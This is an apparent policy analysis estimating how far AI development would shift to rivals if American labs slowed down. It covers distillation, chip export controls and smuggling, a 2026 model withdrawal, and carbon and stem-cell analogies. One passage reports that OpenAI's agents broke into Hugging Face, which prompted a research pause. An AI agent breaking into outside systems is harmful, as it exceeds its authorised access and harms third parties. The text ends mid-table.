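Restricted releases can help test whether distillation is essential, because if it is, Chinese developers should take longer to match an American model that they can't query. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released through a restricted programme in April, could have been a test case, but in June Anthropic put a model of almost the same ability, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Followers therefore had only about nine weeks in which they could see that this level was possible but had little chance to distil a model that had reached it.

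scaling01 tries a cruder version of this idea by looking for a date when Chinese progress became suspiciously fast. On Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, although they had less compute. Distillation could explain this. So could training for the kinds of task in that index, or the fact that the comparison picks out the two fastest-growing Chinese labs. scaling01 does not consider the method a good one.

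### Whether leaders pull followers along

The best argument that China depends heavily on American labs is that it trails them by so little. China has a ninth of America's compute, which is what the United States had about 19 months earlier if compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes. A country with equally good researchers and nothing to copy should therefore be about 19 months behind, but China is only about six or seven months behind. Copying is an obvious candidate to explain the difference, given how much evidence there is of distillation.

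There are other possible explanations. Smuggled and rented chips may make China's real share of compute larger than a ninth, and Chinese engineers may have become better at saving compute out of necessity. The steadiness of the lag is weak evidence that the follower depends on the leader, because a follower whose compute grows at the same rate as the leader's would stay a constant distance behind even if it learned nothing from the leader.

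Whitfill, Snodin and Becker derive a rule that gives some support to the opposite reading, that Chinese developers would soon catch up without help. Under this rule, the speed of progress depends on how fast a developer's compute grows, not on how much it has. Taken literally, this means a small developer would keep its full speed without a leader and catch up in about six months. But the rule describes steady growth, and it may not hold just after a follower loses its main source of ideas.

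A lab that distils because it is cheaper than doing its own research might do more research if better models stopped coming out. MiniMax and Zhipu already use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI, so they would not be starting from nothing. Gan's model leaves out this response, and including it would shorten the catch-up time.

A diffusion share of about one half seems a reasonable central assumption for China, mainly because it fits what is known about compute. With a six-month lead, it gives a catch-up time of just over eight months. The AI Futures Project's one-year estimate is possible but requires either a longer lead or more dependence on American labs than the compute figures suggest. An estimate should also test a diffusion share of zero, since no experiment has ruled out a low share.

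The formula is much less useful for a single American company. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI could still learn from Google, and Chinese developers could distil from both. Nearly all diffusion would continue, so the nearest rival's catch-up time would be close to its raw lag of a few weeks or months.

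## What chip export controls show about replacement

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. This is the closest thing available to an experiment on how a follower copes with less compute. However, export controls cut the follower's inputs while the leader carries on, whereas in a slowdown the leader stops and the follower keeps its inputs. In Gan's equation, controls reduce the follower's own research, but the follower can still copy a leader that keeps advancing.

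The record of chip export controls can help estimate how much Chinese progress depends on chips and how quickly China replaces the chips it can't buy, but it can't show whether China would speed up, slow down or continue as before if American labs stopped.

### The controls from 2022 to late 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that stayed within the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. In December 2024 BIS revised its chip and equipment rules again in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

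The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2025, extended export licensing to most of the world and added a control on model weights. BIS has since stopped enforcing the worldwide licensing, but exporters still need licences to supply Chinese-owned firms outside China (BIS, 2026).

The US government effectively banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences case by case for the much stronger H200. Its rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number that American customers receive. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed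 chips to China in the quarter to late October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

On 16 November BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls through data centres in other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the licences, so the rule's effect on Chinese developers will not be visible for some time.

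### Weaker chips and stockpiles

The simplest replacement for a banned chip is a weaker one that is still legal. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found a 23.6-fold performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips, which the recent loosening of export controls reduces to 3.54-fold. A buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, but then also has to pay for more electricity and networking.

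China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their launch in 2024 and the April 2025 ban, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Their combined peak arithmetic speed equaled that of about 220,000 H100s. The report's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the H20s supplied roughly an eighth of the total.

A developer can keep using chips it bought before a ban. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, which it released more than a year after the October 2023 rule ended legal sales of the H800. A ban can therefore take well over a year to affect the models a developer releases.

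The largest known store of chips is now in Hong Kong, where AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s remain because Beijing has withheld approval for large-scale imports. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so this store equals almost a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covers up to 100,000 chips, but that most must stay outside the mainland. Part of China's present shortage therefore results from Beijing's own choice, and an estimate that attributes all of it to American controls will exaggerate their effect.

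### Smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents combines two methods. The first adds up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, discounts the doubtful ones, and scales up the total to allow for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by the number of chips each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000. The results roughly agree, but both methods depend on guesses about hidden trade. The share of smuggling that comes to light could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

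Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. In customs records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI.

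The three-month H20 ban gives a rough idea of how quickly smugglers can respond. The Financial Times reported that they moved over $1 billion of chips into China during the ban, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. If China had imported H20s evenly over the 12 to 15 months before the ban, it would have received 44,000 to 55,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. On that assumption, smuggled chips replaced 80% to 100% of the lost legal supply. But smuggling was already growing, and some of those chips would have arrived without the ban, so the share replaced because of the ban was probably lower.

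Over the whole period, the share of denied chips that smuggling replaced depends on how many chips China would have bought without controls, which nobody knows. China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production. If it would otherwise have had 2.5 million, controls denied it 1.3 million and smuggling replaced about half of them. If it would have had 4 million, controls denied it 2.8 million and smuggling replaced about a quarter.

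### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. No reliable figures show how much Chinese firms rented, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates how much was available. It starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't provide cloud services, and capacity set aside for American frontier labs. That leaves about 9 million for anyone to rent.

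If Chinese developers rented a tenth of those, they would have almost 50% more compute than China has at home. That would shorten the estimate of how long a pausing American industry could stay ahead. Under the square-root rule, 50% more compute makes a follower's own research 22% faster. With a six-month lag, 39% of the follower's progress would then come from the leader instead of half, and the follower would catch up in 7.6 months instead of 8.3.

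BIS wants the November rule to stop firms from avoiding the existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. How well the rule works will depend on whether data-centre owners can tell who their customers are, since a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere.

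### Domestic chips and more efficient training

Chinese chips have replaced much less than their prominence in the Chinese market suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The estimate accounts for both the performance of each chip and the number produced. The figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

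China has received about 10% of the world's new AI compute since 2022. To keep that share, it would need chips equal to more than a tenth of Nvidia's annual output, because other American companies also make AI chips. Huawei can supply less than two-fifths of that amount. Other Chinese firms add to the total, but according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, controls on chipmaking equipment make mass production more expensive for all Chinese chipmakers, and the software for their chips is unstable and poorly documented. Developers can still train on these chips when they have to, but it costs more.

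Developers can also replace chips with better methods. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programmers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards compressing models and running them more efficiently.

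This is evidence of a change in direction, but it doesn't measure how many chips the new methods saved. The shift may also have had other causes, since it began just as language models became popular everywhere. When a Chinese lab publishes a method that saves compute, American labs can use it too, so it may do little to narrow the gap while both sides are developing AI. During an American halt, only the Chinese labs would use it to advance the frontier.

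### Whether controls hold China back

Some analysts think a shortage of compute seriously limits Chinese developers. Epoch AI's data supports this view, as it estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has just 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Others think export controls delay China only slightly and push it to develop substitutes sooner. They can point to Chinese developers' lag, which has averaged seven months since 2023 despite several rounds of controls.

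This calculation uses Gan's simple model to show how much the lag should have grown. It assumes that controls permanently halve a follower's research compute, which slows its own research by 29% under the square-root rule. It also assumes that the follower starts six months behind and the leader continues at a constant speed. The last three columns are in months.

| Diffusion share before the cut | Initial loss of speed | Eventual lag | Catch-up time before the cut | Catch-up time at the eventual lag |
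|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% | 13.0 | 6.7 | 17.1 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 7.8 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 6% | 6.4 | 12.1 | 14.7 |

A follower that depends little on the leader would be almost 11 months behind after three years, and eventually 13. A follower that gets 80% of its progress from the leader would hardly fall further behind, because a wider gap gives it more to copy.

The measured lags don't show a large increase, and in hacking the lag of open-weight models has shrunk. It is therefore unlikely that controls cut China's compute sharply while China learned little from American labs. But the lag could have stayed short because China copies a lot or because it replaced most of the chips it was denied, and the record can't distinguish between these explanations.

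There is also no comparison case without export controls. Epoch AI's record of the lag starts in 2023, after the first controls, and ChatGPT was released within weeks of those controls and set off a huge expansion of American compute. Without controls, China might have caught up by now, or it might have stayed seven months behind. Short-term comparisons are even less reliable because a ban takes time to affect new models. For example, on one index, Chinese labs began improving faster than American ones soon after the H20 ban, but this is little evidence that the ban helped them.

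The argument that controls speed up substitution is stronger for software than for hardware, because Huawei produces so little compute. Still, Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s suggests it will accept a shortage now to build up its own chip industry. American controls probably strengthened that preference, but they didn't create it. Jin and colleagues trace the goal of technological self-reliance to China's 13th Five-Year Plan, which covered 2016 to 2020.

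For a slowdown, the catch-up times in the table matter more than the lags. At a diffusion share of 0.8, halving the follower's compute adds only 0.4 months to the lag but 2.6 months to the catch-up time. Controls that seem to achieve little while American labs are running could matter considerably more once those labs stop and the follower has to rely on its own chips.

### What tighter controls could add to a pause

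In Gan's main case, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Gan calculates how much several interventions would lengthen that time. The last column gives the chance of a catastrophe if the leader pauses for as long as it can without being overtaken, assuming the danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone.

| Intervention | Catch-up time in months | Longest pause that keeps the lead | Chance of catastrophe |
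|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 12.0 | 29% |
| Growth of follower's research capacity halves | 13.3 | 13.4 | 24% |
| Follower's own research speed falls by 25% | 13.5 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion rate halves | 14.9 | 15.2 | 18% |

The first two interventions are simplified versions of chip controls, and the third represents better security against copying and theft. Halving the growth of research capacity means the follower's compute doubles every 12 months instead of every six. This adds only 1.3 months because the follower starts with the same compute as before and the shortfall grows gradually. Under the square-root rule, a 25% loss of speed would require a 44% cut in research compute, which is a large cut to impose on a country that has been good at finding substitutes.

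The table might suggest that security is much more effective than chip controls, but it compares a halving of diffusion with a much smaller cut in the follower's own research. Gan also derives a rule for small cuts of equal size:

*months added by cutting own research = proportional cut × raw lead*

*months added by cutting diffusion = proportional cut × (catch-up time − raw lead)*

When the catch-up time is twice the raw lead, the two effects are equal. With a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months (0.1 × 6). Cutting both by 10% makes the follower about 10% slower at everything, which adds about 1.2 months, a tenth of the catch-up time.

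The balance changes if the catch-up time is shorter. With a diffusion share of one half, the catch-up time is 8.3 months. A 10% cut in the follower's own research then still adds 0.6 months, but a 10% cut in diffusion adds only about 0.2. Removing 10% of the follower's chips would slow its own research by only about 5%, which adds 0.3 months, so a given percentage cut in chips would gain about as much time as the same cut in diffusion.

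Gan's calculations apply the new restriction on the day the leader stops, with the follower still six months behind. A restriction that begins years earlier also widens the lead before the pause. In the simple model with a diffusion share of 0.8, a 25% cut in the follower's own speed adds 1.8 months if it begins with the pause and 2.2 months if it begins early enough for the lead to widen first.

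An estimate for the United States should count only restrictions that go beyond the present ones, because today's measured lag already reflects China's access to chips under existing controls. The November rule on foreign data centres would count if it works, since all the available lag measurements predate it. But even Gan's larger cuts add only one to three months, so plausible chip controls could extend a pause of about a year, but China could still overtake the United States during a pause of several years.

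## What happened after other one-sided restrictions

In the summer of 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and OpenAI paused part of its research. These are the closest precedents for a one-sided AI slowdown, but neither has a measured leakage rate. Better measurements exist for limits on carbon emissions and for the 2001 US limits on stem-cell funding.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

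Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organisations for defence against cyberattacks. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

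The order restricted the use of two models but did not require Anthropic to stop research. It covered the company's own foreign employees, which may have slowed some work, but every other Claude model stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The case can therefore provide evidence of how customers react when a leading product disappears, but much less evidence of how rivals change their development.

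OpenAI, Anthropic's nearest rival, could not take full advantage of the restrictions on Anthropic. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI did not release the model more widely until July, so customers in June had fewer alternatives than if Anthropic alone had held back.

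Chinese developers faced no such limit. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Nobody can train such a model in a day, so the order did not cause Z.ai to build it, though it may have affected the timing of the launch. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% the following Monday, according to Fortune (2026). A higher share price makes raising money for chips easier, but investors were also reacting to the new model.

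The most detailed data on switching come from OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog study, calculated each developer's weekly share of the text that users sent to models through the service. These are its figures for six of the developers:

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
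| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The study concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but the launch of a cheap and capable model, GLM-5.2, explains GLM's gain better. MiniMax, which was under no restriction, lost 4.3 percentage points between the second and fourth weeks, while Anthropic lost 3.1. GLM's traffic was also below its usual level on each of the three days after the order, and jumped only on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 first appeared in the OpenRouter data. If many people had moved to GLM because Fable had gone, some of them should have moved at once, even allowing for a weekend.

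Anthropic's final share was 8% below its share in the first week and 15% below its share in the week it launched Fable. Its traffic fell by only about 0.3 trillion tokens a week from that week's peak, while GLM's grew by about 2.1 trillion, so most of GLM's growth must have come from new use or from other developers' customers.

Spending by ordinary American businesses shows no loss. Ramp, which manages business expenses, tracks what share of its customers pay each AI developer. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that Anthropic's share rose by 1.4 points to 42.4% in June, while OpenAI's fell by 0.1 points to 39.5%. Only 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models, and 93% of those also paid Anthropic.

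The suspension may still have slowed Anthropic's growth. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports a gain of 3.8 points for April. But growth continued to slow after Fable returned, falling to 1.1 points in July, so the suspension is not an obvious cause of the slowdown. Ramp's measure also counts a business as a customer however little it spends, so a company that kept its subscription but moved half its work elsewhere would still be counted.

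Fable had been on sale for only three days before the order, so few customers can have depended on it yet. Even in the month after its return, it made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI's best model made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. A longer suspension of a model that customers already relied on could have cost Anthropic far more.

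Uncertainty about access may have done more harm than the suspension itself. When Fable returned, it had usage limits and was expected to be charged for separately. Writing about individual subscriptions in July, the software developer Simon Willison judged that OpenAI was winning users simply because they didn't know how long their plans would include Fable (Willison 2026). In Ramp's business data for the same month, however, Anthropic gained more customers than OpenAI.

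Other models already posed the particular danger that worried the government. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Fable had in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable removed almost none of that danger. The same would not be true of Mythos 5's strongest hacking abilities, which Anthropic says no other model matched.

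Some commentators expect the larger effects to appear later. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that misapplied controls encourage foreign competition and that European and Asian customers will look for less erratic suppliers. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, adds that three years of chip restrictions did not open a durable gap with China. These arguments are plausible, and Ramp's figures, which cover only American businesses, can't rule them out. But neither source measures how the June order changed the amount of AI development in China.

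Countries that lose trust in American suppliers are more likely to adopt Chinese models than to build their own. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that almost no other state can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, and that open-weight models are a useful hedge. But China might also restrict access to its models. According to Forkast, Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss barring foreigners from Chinese frontier models. If China did this, customers cut off from an American model would have fewer substitutes.

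### OpenAI's pause of part of its research

OpenAI's pause is closer to a real slowdown, but there is much less information about it. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Axios dates the break-in to August, but it happened in July, so the pause could have begun in either month. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had deactivated and encrypted a research prototype involved in the attack and restricted researchers' access to it.

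Neither report says how long the pause lasted or how much compute it affected, so any response from rivals can't be compared with the size of the cut. There is also no measurement of that response. OpenAI's products stayed on sale, which gave customers little reason to leave, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* shows Anthropic's share of businesses rising by only 0.34 points in August.

In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and within days it announced that an even stronger model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The pause may have been short or narrow, or those models may have been nearly finished when it began. Either way, the leader did not stop long enough for rivals to catch up.

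### Carbon leakage

Climate economists have much more experience estimating leakage. The restrained parties are usually rich countries that limit emissions under an agreement such as the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and the rivals are countries without limits. Economists usually estimate leakage by running a model of the world economy with and without the limits and comparing the rivals' emissions.

The IPCC's 2007 report put leakage from the Kyoto limits at 5% to 20%. In 2014 the economists Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 310 estimates from 25 later studies and found a typical range of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. The average fell to 6% when countries also charged for the carbon in their imports. Export controls on chips could similarly reduce how much AI development shifts to other countries during an American slowdown.

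A few models give far higher results. In 2005 Mustafa Babiker found that leakage could reach 130%, at which point limits in rich countries would raise world emissions. That result requires buyers to treat energy-intensive goods from different countries as identical, and production to become cheaper as factories grow. Buyers then switch completely over a small price difference, and an industry that starts to move abroad keeps moving. The factories it moves to also emit more per tonne of output.

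Results from observed data vary even more than those from models. In 2019 Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence in European manufacturing trade flows that the European Union's carbon market had caused leakage. But permits were cheap for much of the period and many manufacturers received them free, so firms had little reason to move. Studies of manufacturing trade also miss the effect of cheaper fuel on emissions elsewhere, much as figures on AI customers miss the effect of a lab giving up its chips.

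Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr reached almost the opposite result in 2012. They estimated that Kyoto commitments cut countries' domestic emissions by about 7% but left their carbon footprints unchanged. A footprint includes the emissions from making a country's imports, so those emissions seem to have offset nearly the whole cut. However, China's exports were growing very fast in the same years, and that growth is hard to separate from the effect of Kyoto.

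A more basic limit of the comparison is that AI developers can copy one another's advances, while a country's emissions don't depend on copying another's. The carbon figures can therefore suggest how much development effort would shift to other actors, but not how far the AI frontier would move.

### US limits on stem-cell funding

Embryonic stem-cell research is closer to AI in this respect, because researchers build on results from other countries. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. American scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, and foreign scientists were unaffected.

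Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They counted papers that cited the field's founding discoveries, and compared how American and foreign output changed after the policy with changes in research that the policy did not affect. American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and then it shrank. Researchers at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners led the recovery.

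This gap doesn't measure leakage, because the same gap can occur at different leakage rates. Suppose American and foreign scientists would each have written 100 papers without the policy. If the Americans wrote 60 and the foreigners still wrote 100, American output would be 40% behind and leakage would be 0. If the Americans wrote 72 and the foreigners 120, American output would again be 40% behind, but foreigners would have replaced 20 of the 28 missing papers, so leakage would be 0.71. Distinguishing these cases requires an estimate of what foreign scientists would have written without the policy, as well as a comparison between countries.

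The recovery is more informative. Within a few years American scientists found other money and laboratories, so part of the restriction's effect disappeared even within the United States. A law that limited AI research only at the largest American companies might have a similar weakness, if their researchers could continue the work at smaller firms or abroad. AI researchers would find this harder because frontier experiments need far more equipment and leading labs keep most of their methods secret.

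### Which features AI shares

In the carbon models, leakage was highest when production could move easily and buyers saw no difference between suppliers. Existing AI models fit this description well, since users can switch to another model in minutes. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that controls on software and data have generally fared much worse than controls on physical goods. If a slowdown only withholds a model, leakage will therefore be fast wherever a rival sells something nearly as good.

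The development of new frontier models shifts to other actors much less easily than steel production does. A foreign steelworks with spare capacity can raise its output within weeks, but an AI lab needs chips that are already in short supply and data centres that take years to build. Leakage is also lower because followers depend partly on the leader for ideas.

For a slowdown across the whole United States, the 5% to 25% range usually estimated for carbon leakage is a reasonable first guess for leakage in activity. The lower half is more likely because Chinese developers have less room to expand than most foreign factories. A single American firm that slows alone has much closer substitutes. If it gives up its chips, a better starting point is the earlier market calculation, in which rivals bought 22% to 62% of them. None of these cases gives a range for leakage in frontier progress.

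## Worked estimates for one firm and one country

The two estimates label each input by its source. A "measured" input was observed, counted or announced, a "modelled" input came from a formula or simulation, and a "judged" input rests on somebody's opinion. The first estimate is for Anthropic's delay of a single training run, and the second is for a hypothetical two-year halt by the whole United States.

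### Anthropic's six-week delay

Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January to improve security and alignment. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that Anthropic did not yet meet the standard it had set for both, and that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

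Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are so close together, and he adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so by that measure Anthropic is risking a good deal. The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days is for how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, so a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that barely postpones dangerous AI.

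Delaying pretraining alone achieves little because other research continues. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He concedes that such limits would also miss advances made outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a simple version of this proposal would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI.

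The AI Futures Project's model represents rivals only in a limited way. Lifland links to an example run for a waiting period, and its settings include a leading American lab and a Chinese developer. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post that adapts the model, the model also fixes the growth of compute in advance, regardless of progress. A rival that pulls ahead in the model therefore can't use its success to buy more chips. Since Lifland does not attribute the small figure to rivals, the estimate here treats it as Anthropic's own delay, before accounting for any shortening by rivals.

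| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Measured (announced) |
| Delay to dangerous capabilities without rivals | 2–3 days | Modelled |
| Lead over the nearest rival | None to six weeks or more | Judged |
| Rivals' reaction | None | Judged |
| Start of the run without the delay | November | Judged, from Amodei's account |

The last input is uncertain. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay relative to the proper baseline is zero, and there is nothing for rivals to offset. Another commenter replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. That is a fair but not strong reason to accept November as the baseline.

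The table applies the earlier rule, 1 − (lead ÷ delay), to three sizes of delay. The lead is how much later the nearest rival would reach the same milestone. The first delay is the midpoint of the modelled figure. The second is one week, which allows for the slight understatement Lifland suspects, and the third assumes Anthropic loses all six weeks.

| Rival would reach the milestone | Own delay 2.5 days | Own delay 1 week | Own delay 6 weeks |
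|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day later | 60% | 86% | 98% |
| 1 week later | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| 2 weeks later | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| 4 weeks later | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 6 weeks later or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the modelled delay is about right, leakage is zero when Anthropic leads by more than three days. Leakage is 100% when Anthropic is level with or behind a rival. Even then, rivals undo only two or three days of delay, so the percentage means little without the number of days.

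Anthropic's lead in November is hard to establish. In the summer, it was probably no more than a month or two ahead of or behind OpenAI. OpenAI then had failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, which by Parrack's count delayed it by weeks to months in total. These setbacks may have put Anthropic further ahead. They were not a response to Anthropic's delay, so they belong in the baseline and do not count as negative leakage. If Anthropic was ahead, its lead was probably longer than three days, and the best single estimate of leakage is then zero.

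### Waiting periods

Anthropic also promised to try a 14-day waiting period for each new model that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly small. He likens AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and compares the promise to slowing to 85 km/h.

For the sake of argument, Häggström supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level of capability. If all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add 84 days. In practice researchers would keep working with the previous model, so the simulated delays are shorter.

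| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | – |

Lifland gives one range for waits of 60 to 90 days, so matching its lower end to the 60-day wait in the table is an assumption. The figures are medians of wide distributions, and they apply only if the developer keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer waits, Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

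These results all come from versions of the same model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. They do show that the delay is longer for later milestones, because more generations of AI models have had to wait by then. A longer wait also causes a longer delay, but less than proportionally. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by 2.1 days.

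Lifland considers the 14-day wait a bigger step than the six-week pretraining delay, provided that Anthropic keeps it up, because the wait applies to every new model while the delay happens only once.

Leakage from a waiting period again depends on how the lead compares with the delay. Suppose Anthropic alone adopts the rule, and its nearest rival would reach each milestone four weeks after it. A 14-day wait would then leak nothing on either of Lifland's milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leak about 54% on the automation of AI research, because the rival would arrive four weeks into a two-month delay. On white-collar work, the figure would be 74% to 82%. The longer wait would still delay the frontier by four weeks on both milestones, but Anthropic would give up much more for it.

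A national rule that lets researchers use only older models may increase overall risk if one country adopts it alone. In Gan's simulation, where a foreign follower keeps racing, the rule lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that one happens somewhere. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. If applying the same rule to both countries would reduce the danger, leakage in risk is above 100%.

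The AI Futures Project considers that timing an advantage because it thinks the last stretch is the most dangerous, so extra time is most useful there. The disagreement is about how close rivals are at that point. A leader can benefit from slowing down late if its lead is long, but if the lead is short, a rival will go through the most dangerous stretch first. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, suggest combining this kind of lag with a cap on research compute, which slows development immediately. In Gan's simulation, too, limits on research compute spread the delay over the whole period.

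### A 24-month American halt

For the second estimate, suppose that the US government stops all American developers from advancing their models for 24 months, and that China carries on. The AI Futures Project describes a simple way to do this, by requiring companies to use all of their compute to serve outside customers. Any chips they could not use for this would sit idle. The group intends this as a stopgap and would not keep it in place for two years.

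The frontier stands still until China catches up, and then advances only at the speed of China's own research, which is 1 − *d* of the normal speed if *d* is the diffusion share. Dividing the resulting advance by the 24 months of progress that the frontier would normally have made gives

*leakage in frontier progress = (1 − d) × (1 − catch-up time ÷ length of halt)*

The formula applies when the halt is longer than the catch-up time. If the halt is shorter, leakage is 0.

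| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | 6 months | Measured, but the result depends on the benchmark |
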